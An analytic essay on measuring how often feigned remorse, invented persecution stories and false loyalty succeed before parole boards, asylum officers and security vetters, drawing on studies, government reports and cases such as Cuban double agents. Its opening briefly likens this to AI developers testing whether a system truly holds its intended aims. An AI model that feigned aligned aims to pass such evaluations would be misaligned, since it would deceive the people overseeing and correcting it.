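# Why the success rate of feigned sincerity in release and vetting decisions is hard to measure

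## What is being counted, and what the records leave out

Feigned sincerity means presenting remorse, a personal history, loyalty or good aims that one does not have, in order to obtain a favourable decision. Parole boards, asylum officers and security vetters must all deal with it because they grant something valuable based largely on what applicants say about themselves. Some people think the pretence often succeeds, some think it seldom does, and others think nobody can tell from the records these institutions keep. AI developers now face a related problem when they test whether a system really has the aims they intended for it.

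The disputed success rate is the share of feigning applicants who obtain the favourable decision. Calculating it requires ground truth, meaning knowledge, independent of the decision, of whether an applicant was sincere. Institutions seldom have this knowledge, so they usually use a proxy, an observable substitute for what they want to know. For example, a new conviction might serve as a proxy for false remorse.

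### Three decisions about a person

*Remorse in Parole Hearings* (Bronnimann, 2020) defines discretionary parole as a system in which a board decides whether to release a prisoner conditionally, based on its own assessment of that person. The legal standards mostly concern the future. *Release standards and guidelines for discretionary parole systems, 2025* (Prison Policy Initiative, 2025), a collection of US state rules, reports that Alaska's board must find a reasonable probability that the prisoner will live at liberty without breaking the law, and that a California panel must grant parole unless the prisoner currently poses an unreasonable risk of danger to society. In Connecticut, demonstrated remorse is among the statutory signs of rehabilitation. Elsewhere, remorse counts as evidence about risk. *Philosophies and Decision Making in Parole Board Members* (Ruhland, 2020) reports a belief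 that a prisoner without remorse is more likely to offend again. California's regulations have listed signs of remorse among nine criteria of suitability for release, and *How parole boards judge remorse* (Young and Chimowitz, 2022) describes how three rulings of the state's supreme court between 2002 and 2011 gave remorse and insight much greater weight.

A parole decision therefore involves two claims. The claim of remorse is true or false depending on what the prisoner now feels and believes about his crime, while the claim about danger is settled by what he does after release. Settling one does not settle the other, since a man may feel nothing for his victim and still keep out of trouble for the rest of his life.

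An asylum officer has to decide whether the applicant has a well-founded fear of persecution for one of the reasons in the 1951 Refugee Convention. Sweeney writes in *Credibility, Proof and Refugee Law* that applicants in the United Kingdom must show this "to a reasonable degree of likelihood", and that because they tend to have few documents, a lot depends on what they say and how they say it. Sweeney describes the usual credibility assessment as a check for internal consistency, agreement with known facts, and plausibility. American asylum officers apply a similar test. A 2008 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gave the criteria as consistent, detailed and plausible testimony. Whether the claim is true depends on past events (an arrest, a beating, a threat) and present conditions in the home country. Unlike remorse, these are facts that other people could in principle have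 witnessed, but the witnesses and papers are in another country, and sometimes in the hands of the persecutor.

Security vetters ask about character. The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), the common US rules for access to classified information, require adjudicators to weigh a person's loyalty, honesty, discretion and trustworthiness, and to affirmatively find that the person is an acceptable security risk. Under the guidelines, "there is no positive test for allegiance", only negative indicators such as support for acts against the United States. A true answer would describe a settled disposition, and the vetter needs that disposition to last. An officer who is loyal at 25 and sells secrets at 45 did not deceive anyone at the first interview, but the agency's files will show a cleared employee who turned out to be a spy.

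### Who counts as a feigner

Young and Chimowitz drew on interviews with 25 California parole commissioners, about a third of those in the state at the time. They call the commissioners' task "literally impossible", since nobody can read another person's heart and mind. They also distinguish false remorse from an ordinary lie. Some statements about remorse are plainly true or false, such as a prisoner's claim that he thinks of his victim's pain every day, but remorse also involves accepting responsibility, inner distress and a particular relation between past and present feelings. Bronnimann adds that the law has no agreed definition of remorse, no agreed signs of it and no settled balance between grief for one's own lost opportunities and empathy for the victim. A prisoner who is somewhat sorry for his victim and very sorry for himself may count as sincere under one definition and as a feigner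 under another, so the number of feigners depends partly on the definition used.

Other applicants give unreliable accounts without feigning anything. Several commissioners told Young and Chimowitz that they compared a prisoner's account with earlier transcripts or official documents, and took discrepancies as a sign that the prisoner lacked remorse or insight. One described a man who remembered firing one shot, although the autopsy report documented two bullets. Poor memory would explain that discrepancy as well as evasion would. In April 2013, according to Prison Legal News, a California appeal court held that a board cannot rationally infer lack of insight from a prisoner's inability to remember the crime if he accepts responsibility for it and has expressed genuine remorse. Consistency checks in asylum interviews carry the same risk, since a torture survivor who gives two dates for one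 arrest can fail the check without having lied.

Security screening questions can be ambiguous. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), an expert committee's review of the science, gives the example of asking employees whether they ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. Without clear criteria for answering "yes", examinees may believe they are lying when their answer is true, or telling the truth when it is false.

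Medwed (2008) points out in *The Innocent Prisoner's Dilemma* that parole boards normally presume guilt because they lack the resources to verify claims of innocence, and that prisoners have presumably learned from one another that remorse is nearly essential for release. An innocent man who professes remorse to get out fits the definition of a feigner. He may also be no danger to anyone, in which case the board has misjudged his feelings but reached the right result under its statute.

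An official who approves a feigner has not always been deceived. In its 1998 note on the burden and standard of proof, UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, treats a claim as credible when it is coherent, plausible, consistent with generally known facts and so "capable of being believed". The applicant does not have to fully convince the adjudicator of every fact, so an officer can doubt parts of an account and still have to accept the claim. Similarly, a California parole panel may have to grant parole to a prisoner it suspects of feigning sincerity, because it needs some evidence of current danger to refuse.

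US security vetters follow the opposite rule and must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. Two officials with equally good judgement and equal suspicions could therefore accept the asylum applicant and reject the would-be intelligence officer. The success rate of feigning reflects the whole procedure, including the burden of proof, so it should not be used to measure how well officials detect pretence.

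Refusals need the same care, because a board can turn down an insincere prisoner for other reasons. Hawaii's authority may deny parole to a prisoner who has no viable plan for life outside. One California commissioner told Young and Chimowitz about a man who had covered his gang tattoos with a large cross and offered it as proof that he had left the gang. The commissioner counted the cross against release because prison rules forbid tattoos. If the man was feigning his change of heart, the commissioner didn't need to detect it to hold the tattoo against him.

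### Four cells and two rates

Crossing the applicant's true state with the decision gives four cells.

| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Sincere** | A sincere person obtains release, protection or clearance | A sincere person stays in prison, loses protection or loses the post |
| **Feigning** | The pretence succeeds, whether the official believed it or merely lacked grounds to refuse | The pretence fails, whether the official saw through it or refused for another reason |

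People easily confuse two rates that both have the number of approved feigners as their numerator. The success rate divides that number by all feigners, while the share of feigners among the approved divides it by everyone approved. Suppose ten people feign and all of them are approved, along with 990 sincere applicants. The success rate is 100 per cent, and the share of feigners among the approved is 1 per cent. Officials who say that nearly everyone they approved was genuine and critics who say that anyone with a good story gets in could both be right about that office.

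Two further quantities matter. The base rate is the share of all applicants who feign sincerity, and the exposure rate is the share of approved feigners who are later found out.

### What each institution can fill in

All three institutions know how many people they approved and how many they refused. US agencies, for example, must record their clearance decisions in government databases. But the institutions have no way to tell how many people in either group were sincere and how many were feigning.

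Vetters have the best information about the spies they catch, who are approved feigners if they were already disloyal when they applied. Applicants they refuse never get access to secrets, so they never get the chance to betray any. A few refused feigners are confirmed because they confess during screening or submit a document that proves false, but these are the clumsy ones.

Parole boards face a harder measurement problem, because even the failures they discover are only indirect evidence of feigned remorse. Police and courts can show that a released prisoner has committed a new crime, but this does not prove that his remorse at the hearing was false, since remorseful people also reoffend. A released prisoner who stays out of court may have felt no remorse. Nobody can observe how prisoners who were refused parole would have behaved outside. Statisticians use the term "selective labels"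 for cases like this, where outcomes are observable only for people who received one of the possible decisions.

Asylum authorities sometimes cancel protection because the applicant obtained it wrongly, for example through false statements. This is a withdrawal for deception. It differs from revoking protection because conditions in the home country have improved, and a statistic that merges the two cannot be used to count feigners. Prosecutions of people who prepare claims also expose deception. GAO, in a later report on asylum fraud, described a New York investigation in which prosecutors had charged 30 defendants by March 2014. Among the applicants associated with the accused lawyers and preparers, 829 had received asylum from US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the agency that employs the asylum officers, and 3,709 from the immigration courts. These 4,538 grants are under suspicion,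 but association with an accused lawyer does not prove that a particular client lied, so the total is not a count of exposed feigners. It also excludes applicants who invented a story without professional help.

The American authorities also lacked a good measure of how hard they were looking for fraud. GAO found that the immigration service had no reliable data on how many asylum fraud investigations it had conducted. GAO had already reported in 2008 that the body running the immigration courts "lacked measures of fraud". Without a measure of effort, a low count of detected cases could mean that few people were feigning or that few investigators were looking.

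Counting the applicants whom officers refused because they disbelieved them cannot fill the other half of the bottom row, because the files contain the officers' opinions, and the accuracy of those opinions is in question. Most asylum officers who answered GAO's 2007 survey found it moderately or very difficult to identify various kinds of fraud, and 38 of 40 supervisors said that officers had a moderate or great need for more training in assessing credibility. Supervisors sign off on every decision after checking that it has support in law and that the officer followed procedure. They need not agree with the decision, so their signature adds no independent evidence about whether the applicant told the truth.

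### One record, three populations

Suppose an institution decides on 1,000 applicants, approves 400, and in the following years exposes 40 of those 400 as feigners. Assume, generously, that every exposure is correct. The institution's record then consists of these three numbers, and each row of the next table is consistent with all of them.

| Feigners among the 1,000 | Feigners approved | Success rate of feigning | Exposure rate | Share of feigners among the approved | Share of sincere applicants approved |
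|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 80% | 12.5% | 39% |
| 200 | 160 | 80% | 25% | 40% | 30% |
| 400 | 40 | 10% | 100% | 10% | 60% |

The institution's annual report would look the same whether there were 400 feigners or 200. With 400, the institution judges well, turning away nine in ten of them and later catching all the rest. With 200, it does very badly, since feigners fare better than honest applicants and three-quarters of those who get through are never found out.

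The arithmetic behind the table is short. Multiply the base rate by the success rate and then by the exposure rate, and the result is the share of all applicants whom the institution approves and later exposes:

base rate × success rate × exposure rate = 40 ÷ 1,000 = 0.04

The three rows are 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8, 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25, and 0.4 × 0.1 × 1, which all equal 0.04. The institution observes only the product, not the three factors, so a change in the product is also hard to interpret. If exposures double the next year while the number of applicants stays the same, more people may be feigning sincerity, the same number may be doing it more skilfully, or investigators may have become better at detecting it.

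The record doesn't rule out the row with 200 feigners, which implies that the board approved pretenders more readily than sincere people. It is reasonable to expect that no competent board would do this, but that expectation comes from outside the record, and the interviews by Young and Chimowitz give some cause to doubt it. The commissioners favoured prisoners who kept to the official version of the crime, blamed only themselves and credited prison programmes with their change. A practised pretender can learn to do all of this. A sincere prisoner who remembers the night differently from the police report, or who reads haltingly from notes because he speaks badly, may do worse. The commissioners also said that they distrusted rehearsed "buzzwords" and used unexpected questions to get behind them, which should make pretenders less likely to succeed. The three numbers in the record don't show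 which of these effects is stronger.

### Why the base rate matters

The base rate makes the two rates defined above diverge, and the best-known illustration is in the National Research Council's review. The committee imagined 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph test with an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It considered this more accurate than real polygraph screening could be. The examiner can choose how suspicious a reading has to be before an employee fails.

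| | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Threshold set to spare loyal employees | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

At the suspicious setting, the examiner flags eight of the ten spies along with 1,598 of their loyal colleagues, or about 200 false alarms for every spy caught. At the lenient setting, false alarms fall to 39, but eight of the ten spies pass.

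If a pass counts as the favourable decision, the success rate of feigning under the lenient threshold is 80 per cent, while spies make up 8 of the 9,959 people who pass, or 0.08 per cent. The agency could truthfully announce that more than 99.9 per cent of the staff who passed were loyal. It could say nearly the same if it scrapped the test and cleared everyone, because 99.9 per cent of the workforce was loyal to begin with. The suspicious threshold cuts the success rate to 20 per cent, but the share of spies among those who pass falls only from 0.08 to 0.02 per cent. When feigners are rare, nearly everyone approved can therefore be loyal at almost any success rate for feigning.

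The committee compared this workforce with a second group of 10,000 criminal suspects, 5,000 of them guilty, and assumed the same test. With the suspicious threshold, 83 per cent of the suspects who fail are guilty, whereas 99.5 per cent of the employees who fail are innocent. The guilty still have a 20 per cent chance of passing, so 1,000 of them pass, along with about 4,200 innocent suspects at the same error rates. Roughly 19 per cent of the suspects who pass are therefore guilty, compared with about 1 in 4,200 of the employees who pass, although the test and the deceivers' success rate are the same in both groups.

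The National Research Council found that the base rate affects the number of false alarms per correct detection far more than the test's accuracy or threshold does. It also stated that actual base rates "are never known for any type of screening situation", though one can sometimes set rough limits. The limit is low for the gravest offences by security staff. The council's committee knew of one major spy caught among the perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history, and judged that major threats make up far less than 1 per cent of staff in the security agencies even if there are ten times as many as the press has reported. It thought the rate was probably far higher for lesser breaches, such as telling a spouse something classified.

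No such limit is available for parole. Very few employees would consider spying for a foreign power, but nearly every prisoner who comes before a board wants to be released and has reason to display remorse whether he feels it or not. The base rate of feigned remorse could be 5 per cent or 50 per cent, and a board could not tell which from the number of prisoners it approved and the number who returned to prison.

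## The case that feigned sincerity often succeeds

People who think feigned sincerity often succeeds point first to the applicant's advantages over the official. The applicant badly wants a favourable answer, has usually had months or years to prepare, and is the main source of information about his own feelings or past. The official meets him only briefly before deciding. In lie-detection experiments, most people do only slightly better than chance, which gives little reason to think the official will see through him.

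That argument shows only that pretence could succeed. The evidence that it does succeed comes from cases where outsiders learned something the officials making the decision had not known or could not prove. Psychologists have compared prisoners' personality scores with their release records, an informer has described how New York law offices invented asylum claims, and a Cuban defector told the CIA who its Cuban agents were really working for.

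### Psychopathy and release from prison

The best-known parole evidence is Canadian. *Crime Profiles and Conditional Release Performance of Psychopathic and Non-Psychopathic Sexual Offenders* (Porter, Ten Brinke and Wilson, 2009) reviewed the correctional files of 310 male federal prisoners. It grouped the men by type of offence and by score on the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, on which an assessor rates traits such as superficial charm, manipulativeness and lack of remorse. The diagnostic cut-off is 30 out of 40. *Investigation of the Criminal and Conditional Release Profiles of Canadian Federal Offenders* (Porter, Birt and Boer, 2001) had found 93 of 317 such prisoners in the psychopathic range. In the 2009 study, the psychopathic men had committed more violent and non-violent offences than the others but were about 2.5 times as likely to obtain conditional release, the Canadian term for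 parole and other supervised release.

Porter and colleagues had predicted this, expecting psychopathic sexual offenders to win release by "putting on a good show" at the hearing and then do badly in the community. They concluded that psychopathic men have "a great proficiency in persuading parole boards" and called for urgent training for the people who deal with them.

The men's outcomes after release fit the prediction. According to *Get out of jail early in Canada*, Maclean's summary of the study, the 90 men whom the researchers classed as psychopaths were more likely to reoffend and returned to prison after about one year, compared with about two for the others. Porter told the BBC that psychopathy is "largely unchangeable" and that nobody can create a conscience in an adult who never had one. If he is right, no prison programme had given these men real remorse, and any remorse they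 showed the board was feigned.

The ratio of 2.5 compares the psychopathic men's release rate with that of the other men, so it does not show how often the psychopathic men succeeded. The ratio would be 2.5 if 50 per cent of the psychopathic men and 20 per cent of the others obtained release, but also if the figures were 10 and 4 per cent, in which case nine in ten psychopathic men failed. The ratio does determine the make-up of the released group. With 90 psychopathic men in a sample of 310, about half of those released would be psychopathic whatever the overall release rate, because 90 × 2.5 is 225, close to the number of other men, 220. So the finding could mean that boards released a worrying mixture of men while still refusing most of the psychopathic ones.

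The explanation is also less secure than the ratio. The researchers worked from files and did not watch any hearings, so the "good show" is their interpretation of why the men obtained release. A man with no capacity for remorse is pretending if he professes it, but a high score does not mean that he professed it or that the board relied on what he said. The board may have released him because he had a job offer and somewhere to live. Some men in the comparison group must have feigned remorse too, since plenty of people who are not psychopaths can lie about being sorry. The quick returns to prison suggest that the boards underestimated the danger, which is a different mistake from believing false remorse.

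The number of applications could matter as well. Porter and colleagues coded each man's complete history of conditional release, and a man who commits more crimes and returns to prison sooner may have more occasions to apply. If every application has a 20 per cent chance of success, a man who applies three times has a 49 per cent chance of obtaining release at least once. That is 2.4 times the chance of a man who applies once, though he is no more persuasive. This problem affects a ratio only if it is calculated per man rather than per application.

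If charm and false remorse win offenders release, the traits behind them should predict release on their own. Krstic, Harris and Knight (2021), in *Psychopathy and Sexual Aggression*, examined this among 207 men from a long-term follow-up at a Massachusetts treatment centre for sexually dangerous offenders. They used the checklist's two parts separately. Factor 1 covers interpersonal and affective traits, including charm, manipulation and lack of remorse, and Factor 2 covers an impulsive, antisocial lifestyle.

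Factor 1 scores were unrelated to the parole boards' decisions. Men with higher Factor 2 scores were more likely to obtain gradual release, which surprised the researchers. But among men who scored high on Factor 2, those with pronounced Factor 1 traits were less likely to be released. Because a man needs high scores on both factors to reach the diagnostic cut-off, the manipulative traits counted against the Massachusetts men who most resembled the Canadian psychopaths. This was an unusual group, though, and psychopathy did not predict reoffending in it either, possibly because so many of the men had child victims.

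A much larger study also had different results from the Canadian one. In *Influence of the HCR-20, LS/CMI, and PCL-R on Decisions About Parole Suitability*, Guy, Kusaj and colleagues (2014) studied 5,181 California prisoners serving life sentences, whom psychologists assessed in 2009 and 2010 with the Psychopathy Checklist and two broader risk instruments. The board granted parole to 11 per cent. Prisoners whom the psychologists rated as low risk were far more likely to be granted parole than those rated moderate or high, and psychopathy scores had little further influence on the board's decisions once the two broader instruments were taken into account.

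Psychopathic prisoners in California probably still had a worse than average chance of release. Checklist scores were associated with the psychologists' overall risk rating, and prisoners with a high rating were refused more often. This may be because a written risk assessment gives commissioners evidence to weigh against a good performance. If so, the success rate of feigning may vary a great deal with what other information the board has about the prisoner.

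California's low grant rate also limits the claim that pretence succeeds. The number of successful feigners cannot exceed the number of people approved, so the share of prisoners who feigned remorse multiplied by their success rate was at most 0.11. If half of these prisoners feigned remorse, no more than 22 per cent of the feigners succeeded. The success rate could have been close to 100 per cent only if roughly a tenth of the prisoners or fewer were feigning. If most of these prisoners feigned remorse, then most of the feigners failed, at least for the time being. Life prisoners usually get further hearings, and five hearings with an 11 per cent chance at each would give a 44 per cent chance of release.

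### Invented asylum claims

The New York prosecutions of asylum preparers, which the authorities called Operation Fiction Writer, mostly concerned claims by Chinese clients. The applications often followed one of three stories: a forced abortion under China's family planning policy, persecution for Christian belief, or persecution for supporting an opposition party or the Falun Gong movement. According to GAO's *Asylum* (2015), the asylum service granted 829 of the 5,773 applications that the preparers had filed there.

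One of the people who wrote the stories later described the work in *Thousands could be deported as government targets asylum mills’ clients*, a report by the American public radio network NPR. He goes by the name Lawrence and estimates that he wrote 500 to 600 fake accounts over a couple of years. He started with true details about a client and worked them into a larger tale of persecution that met the legal criteria. He compiled a study guide for the people who coached clients, and had the firm's interpreters note what each asylum officer tended to ask and which answers the officer seemed to prefer.

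One client, Zhenyi Li, had chosen to have an abortion in China and had sometimes gone to church growing up. Lawrence turned this into a story of a forced abortion and a violent crackdown on her religion. Li won asylum at her first attempt, in June 2011. Lawrence told NPR that officers and judges are "buried by this kind of fake story every day" and so don't know what a real one should look like.

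Li's case is a confirmed success for feigning, because both the writer and the applicant admit the story was false. Lawrence's other stories could be more informative, because he knew he had invented them, and anyone who matched them with the decisions could work out the success rate for coached applicants at his firm.

The share of the preparers' clients who won asylum is uncertain. The 829 grants are 14 per cent of the 5,773 applications, but when an officer turns down an applicant who has no other lawful status, the case goes to an immigration judge, so a client could lose at the interview and win in court. Adding the 3,709 court grants to the 829 and dividing by 5,773 gives 79 per cent. That figure is too high, because some of the people who won in court had never applied to the asylum service and first claimed asylum as a defence against removal. The two counts also cover different groups,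 since GAO counted the applications of preparers who were charged and the court grants of people linked to preparers who were convicted. The true share for the 5,773 is probably between 14 and 79 per cent, a range compatible with either view of how often lies succeed.

GAO warned that the number of fraudulent claims among these grants is unknown, and one client's case supports the warning. In the South China Morning Post's *Chinese clients of New York 'asylum mill' lawyers may face deportation threat*, the immigration lawyer Chen Yonghui describes a woman whose asylum the government tried to cancel because a convicted lawyer had represented her. Chen argued that the government had to prove she had made up her claim, and she kept her asylum. He would not say whether the claim was true, and the outcome does not show whether it was.

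The same newspaper interviewed Jennifer, a Chinese businesswoman who won asylum in California for religious persecution. She called herself a Christian, though "not so devoted", and said a writer in her lawyer's office had exaggerated her story, which she then had to memorise. She was feigning in the sense used here, because part of the history she presented was false. But another Christian with a similarly embellished story might have a real fear of persecution and qualify for asylum on the true facts. Counting false stories would therefore overstate how many people received protection they did not need.

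Asylum officers in seven of the eight US asylum offices told GAO that they had granted asylum in cases where they suspected fraud, and those in the eighth did not respond on this point. Officers need legally sufficient evidence to deny a claim for fraud, and those in three offices said that fraud was difficult to prove. Government lawyers in immigration court had the same difficulty, and those at one location told GAO that they had no incentive to litigate fraud cases because these require so much time and evidence.

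These answers suggest that training officers to spot liars would achieve less than critics hope, unless the officers could also confirm their suspicions. The answers can't be used to estimate how often pretence succeeds without fooling anybody, because an officer who had made only one doubtful grant in a whole career could answer yes, and some of the suspected applicants were presumably telling the truth.

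Officers had few ways to verify applicants' claims. From fiscal year 2010 through 2014, the asylum offices sent only 111 requests for officials abroad to verify a document or an event, while annual applications to the service and the courts together rose from about 47,000 to 108,000. Replies came late, and confidentiality rules generally stopped officials from revealing abroad that someone had applied for asylum. Officers also rarely used the government's forensic laboratory, which generally could not authenticate foreign police reports or medical records because it had no genuine examples for comparison.

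Over the same period, the immigration service ended the asylum of 374 people for fraud. With so little checking, that number would have been small however common fraud was. The service drafted a study of asylum fraud in 2009 but never released it. Li's exposure shows how much detection can depend on luck. She admitted the invention to the FBI while cooperating against the law firm, and the immigration service later quoted her statements when it moved to end her asylum.

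### The CIA's false agents

Intelligence services have discovered deception in a larger share of the people they approved. The CIA's *Observations on Double Agent* defines a double agent as someone who secretly works for two services and withholds significant information from one of them, either knowingly, on the other's instructions, or unknowingly, because the other manipulates him. Only an agent who withholds information knowingly is feigning loyalty.

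On 6 June 1987, Florentino Aspillaga, a major in Cuban intelligence, drove an embassy car from Czechoslovakia to Vienna and gave himself up to American diplomats. According to *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War*, a newspaper column Anderson and Van Atta wrote nine months later, he told the CIA that nearly every spy it had recruited in Cuba since the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion had been working for Fidel Castro.

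Cuba soon confirmed part of the story. In July its state television broadcast film of American officials apparently servicing hiding places outside Havana, and presented Cubans who said they had penetrated the CIA. The Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, 'Double Agents' Claim* describes a press conference at which ten of these agents displayed radios and hollow rocks they said the CIA had supplied. One claimed to have received a CIA medal. US officials called the campaign an attempt to endanger American diplomats and distract Cubans from problems at home. According to Time, Castro was willing to unmask so many of his own agents simply because Aspillaga had already blown their cover.

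Two former CIA men later gave counts. Brian Latell, a retired Cuba analyst, interviewed Aspillaga in 2007 and published *Castro's Secrets* in 2012. Benjamin Fischer, formerly the CIA's chief historian, wrote a journal article accusing the agency of "recruiting double agents on an industrial scale". Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* reports on the article at length. MercoPress' *Fidel Castro an unchallenged master-spy, admits veteran CIA analyst in a book* (2012) and Coffey's review in the CIA's journal, also titled *Castro's Secrets* (2012), both give Latell's figure but describe the agents differently.

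| Account | Number of false agents | How they came to serve Cuba |
|---|---|---|
| Latell, as reported by MercoPress | Four dozen in Cuba | Cuba recruited them, preferably as impressionable teenagers, and Castro ran them personally |
| Latell, as reviewed by Coffey | More than four dozen in Cuba | Cuba discovered the CIA's spies and turned them, and also planted others |
| Fischer, as reported by Washington Free Beacon | Some four dozen in Cuba, and nearly 100 including East Germany and the Soviet Union, later Russia | They pretended to work for the CIA while loyal to communist services |
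| Cuban television, as reported by Washington Free Beacon | 27 | Cuba presented them as its own agents |

Latell and Fischer agree about Cuba, but their agreement adds little evidence, because Fischer drew on Latell and both accounts trace back to Aspillaga. According to the Kirkus review of *Castro's Secrets*, many of Latell's new allegations come from conversations with Aspillaga. The two accounts also differ on how long the deception lasted. Latell's figure of almost three decades fits a network that began after Castro took power in 1959 and collapsed in 1987. The 40 years given in the report of Fischer's article cannot be right for Cuba.

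A former US counter-intelligence expert quoted in the Miami Herald in September 1987 thought Aspillaga sounded "more like a cop" than a major intelligence officer and warned that he could be misleading the Americans. But the central claim doesn't depend on Aspillaga alone. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, acknowledged that double agents had duped the agency in Cuba and East Germany. Unlike Cuban officials, Gates had no obvious motive to exaggerate Cuba's success.

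The claims about East Germany go further. Markus Wolf, the country's foreign intelligence chief, wrote in his memoirs that by the late 1980s every CIA agent who had worked there had either been under East German control from the start or changed sides later. Two officers of the Stasi, the East German security ministry, wrote that they had detected every CIA operation on their territory. Their statement supports only part of Wolf's, because detecting an operation is easier than controlling every agent in it. Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director of the CIA, confirmed the failure and said that it had lasted more than 20 years.

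If these accounts are broadly right, nearly everyone the CIA accepted as an agent in Cuba and East Germany was false. The success rate of feigned sincerity could still have been low, because it also depends on how many false volunteers the CIA turned away. Suppose Cuba sent 480 false volunteers and the CIA accepted 48 of them, along with two honest recruits. Then 96 per cent of the accepted agents would be false, even though the CIA had rejected nine out of ten false volunteers. Cuban intelligence could have calculated the success rate because it knew whom it had sent, but the CIA could not.

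Latell's and Fischer's totals also combine two kinds of failure. All ten agents at the Havana press conference said they had worked for Cuban intelligence before they met the CIA, which would mean they had feigned loyalty from the start. But an agent whom Cuba caught and turned may have been sincere when the CIA recruited him. In that case the recruiters judged him correctly, and he later deceived the officers who were supposed to notice that he had changed sides.

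Somewhat like the asylum officers, the CIA seems to have relied on some agents despite its suspicions. In 1995 it admitted that over eight years it had issued 35 intelligence reports with information from Soviet and Russian double agents, and another 60 with information from sources it suspected Moscow controlled. The Washington Free Beacon reports Fischer's charge that the agency kept handling agents it knew were frauds. In its defence, the agency said that even agents under enemy control had supplied some good intelligence.

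Latell's arrest figures help to explain how such a deception could last. MercoPress reports that American authorities arrested only four Cuban spies between 1959 and 1995, then more than ten times as many between 1998 and 2011. The United States had stepped up its counter-intelligence work after Aspillaga's defection, which may explain part of the increase. Latell recalled that before 1987 the Americans had "grossly underestimated the Cubans", so they would have had little reason to look for deception.

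Agents run by a state have advantages that an ordinary applicant lacks. Their intelligence service can choose people who suit the other side's needs, train them, and give them accurate information to hand over as proof of good faith. It also controls much of what the other side could use to check their stories. A Cuban defector told Latell that when his service learned which Latin American a CIA officer wanted to recruit, "we'd beat them to the punch". Coffey reports a defector's claim that 95 per cent of Cuba's agents worked without pay because they believed in the revolution. People like that may be better at keeping up a pretence for 20 years than someone who lies once to get a job.

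The screening also differed, because these agents were foreign informants who never went through the vetting that a CIA employee must pass. The two Stasi officers admitted that East Germany had tried and failed to place agents inside the CIA itself. Staff vetting can also fail against a hostile state, as it did with Ana Belen Montes, who spied for Cuba from within the US Defense Intelligence Agency until her arrest in 2001. But the near-total failure of screening among foreign agents is a poor guide to the success rate among people who apply for security clearance, and a worse one for parole, where a prisoner usually has to prepare his performance alone. The New York asylum clients fell in between. They had a writer, a coach and notes on the officer who might interview them, and an applicant who invents a story without such help may be much easier to catch.

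## The case that feigned sincerity seldom succeeds

The New York asylum mills and Cuba's double agents are known because they were exposed. A collection of exposed frauds doesn't show how many honest people the same officials approved. People who think feigned sincerity seldom succeeds prefer to review everyone an institution approved, suspicious or not, and count how many are found to have lied.

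In 2019 and 2020, Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) completed 423,346 reviews of people who already had protection, most of whom it had no particular reason to doubt. In 2,384 cases, or about one in 180, it concluded that it should never have granted protection. If lying to asylum officials were both common and easy, the reviews should have exposed far more people.

### How the reviews worked

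German law used to require the agency to review every grant of protection within three years, whether or not anything suggested a mistake. The limit later rose to as much as five years for people recognised between 2015 and 2017. Members of parliament wrote, in the preamble to questions answered in the Bundesregierung (federal government) paper *Ergänzende Informationen zur Asylstatistik für das Jahr 2020*, that Austria was the only other EU country known to have a similar rule. The agency opened 3,170 reviews in 2016, more than 77,000 in 2017 and about 205,000 in 2019. From August 2017 it also brought forward reviews of people it had recognised in writing or without identity papers. A paper of the Deutscher Bundestag (federal parliament) mentions this as a response to the case of the soldier Franco A.

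In many reviews, the agency looked only at the file. In others, it tested identity documents for forgery or summoned the refugee to a new interview. Flüchtlingsrat NRW (2019), a refugee council, notes that a law in force since 12 December 2018 obliged refugees to cooperate. The agency could fine people who refused, and by mid-2021 it had done so in 633 cases. In 2019 it interviewed 84,370 people, according to the Bundesregierung's *Ergänzende Informationen zur Asylstatistik für 2019 und das laufende Jahr 2020*. The refugee organisation Pro Asyl complained that these interviews often amounted to second asylum hearings, and that some questions were attempts to construct grounds for taking protection away. If the complaint is fair, the interviewers were at least looking for reasons to revoke protection.

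After a review, the agency could confirm the person's status, revoke it because circumstances had changed (*Widerruf*), or withdraw it because the original grant was wrong (*Rücknahme*). Withdrawal is the remedy for false statements about identity or origin. From early 2018, for example, the agency assumed conditions had changed for people who had fled the Islamic State in Iraqi Kurdistan, so it could revoke their protection even if they had told the truth.

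In 2020 the agency took protection away in 8,710 cases, of which only 1,399 were withdrawals. Counting all 8,710 as exposed deception would overstate it about sixfold.

### What the reviews found

Nearly all these statistics come from the government's answers to written questions from members of Die Linke, a left-wing party opposed to routine reviews. Each printed document opens with the questioners' preamble, which repeats numbers from earlier answers and adds the party's interpretation. The government's new answers follow. The government reports withdrawals separately for four forms of protection, so each total marked "government answer" below is the sum of four numbers.

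| Period | Review decisions | Withdrawals for deception | Share | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2019 | over 62,000 | 329 | 0.5% | Questioners' preamble |
| All of 2019 | 170,406 | 985 | 0.6% | Government answer |
| 2020 | 252,940 | 1,399 | 0.6% | Government answer |
| January to May 2021 | 77,085 | 575 | 0.7% | Government answer |
| 2022 | – | – | about 2% | Questioners' preamble |
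| January to August 2023 | 13,409 | 233 | 1.7% | Government answer |
| 2024 | 52,613 | 366 | 0.7% | Questioners' preamble |
| January to November 2025 | 41,887 | 310 | 0.7% | Government answer |

The 2022 and 2023 rows come from the Bundesregierung's *Ergänzende Informationen zur Asylstatistik für das erste Halbjahr 2023*, and the last two from its *Ergänzende Informationen zur Asylstatistik für das Jahr 2025* (2026). For the first row, the German broadcaster DW reported in 2019 that about 330 people had lost asylum "due to dishonesty". Ulla Jelpke, who had asked for the figures, told the press it was absurd to have hundreds of officials doing blanket checks.

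Routine reviews ended at the turn of 2022 to 2023, and the agency has since needed a specific reason to open one. Members of the right-wing AfD party complained about this change in the questions that prompted the Bundesregierung's *Reduzierte Prüfung von Erstanträgen auf Asyl*. Selecting more suspicious cases should raise the share of withdrawals, which may explain the 2023 figure but can't explain the 2022 one. The return to 0.7 per cent probably reflects old cases. In 2024 the agency opened 17,578 reviews but decided 52,613, so at least 66 per cent of that year's decisions were on reviews opened in earlier years, many of them presumably routine.

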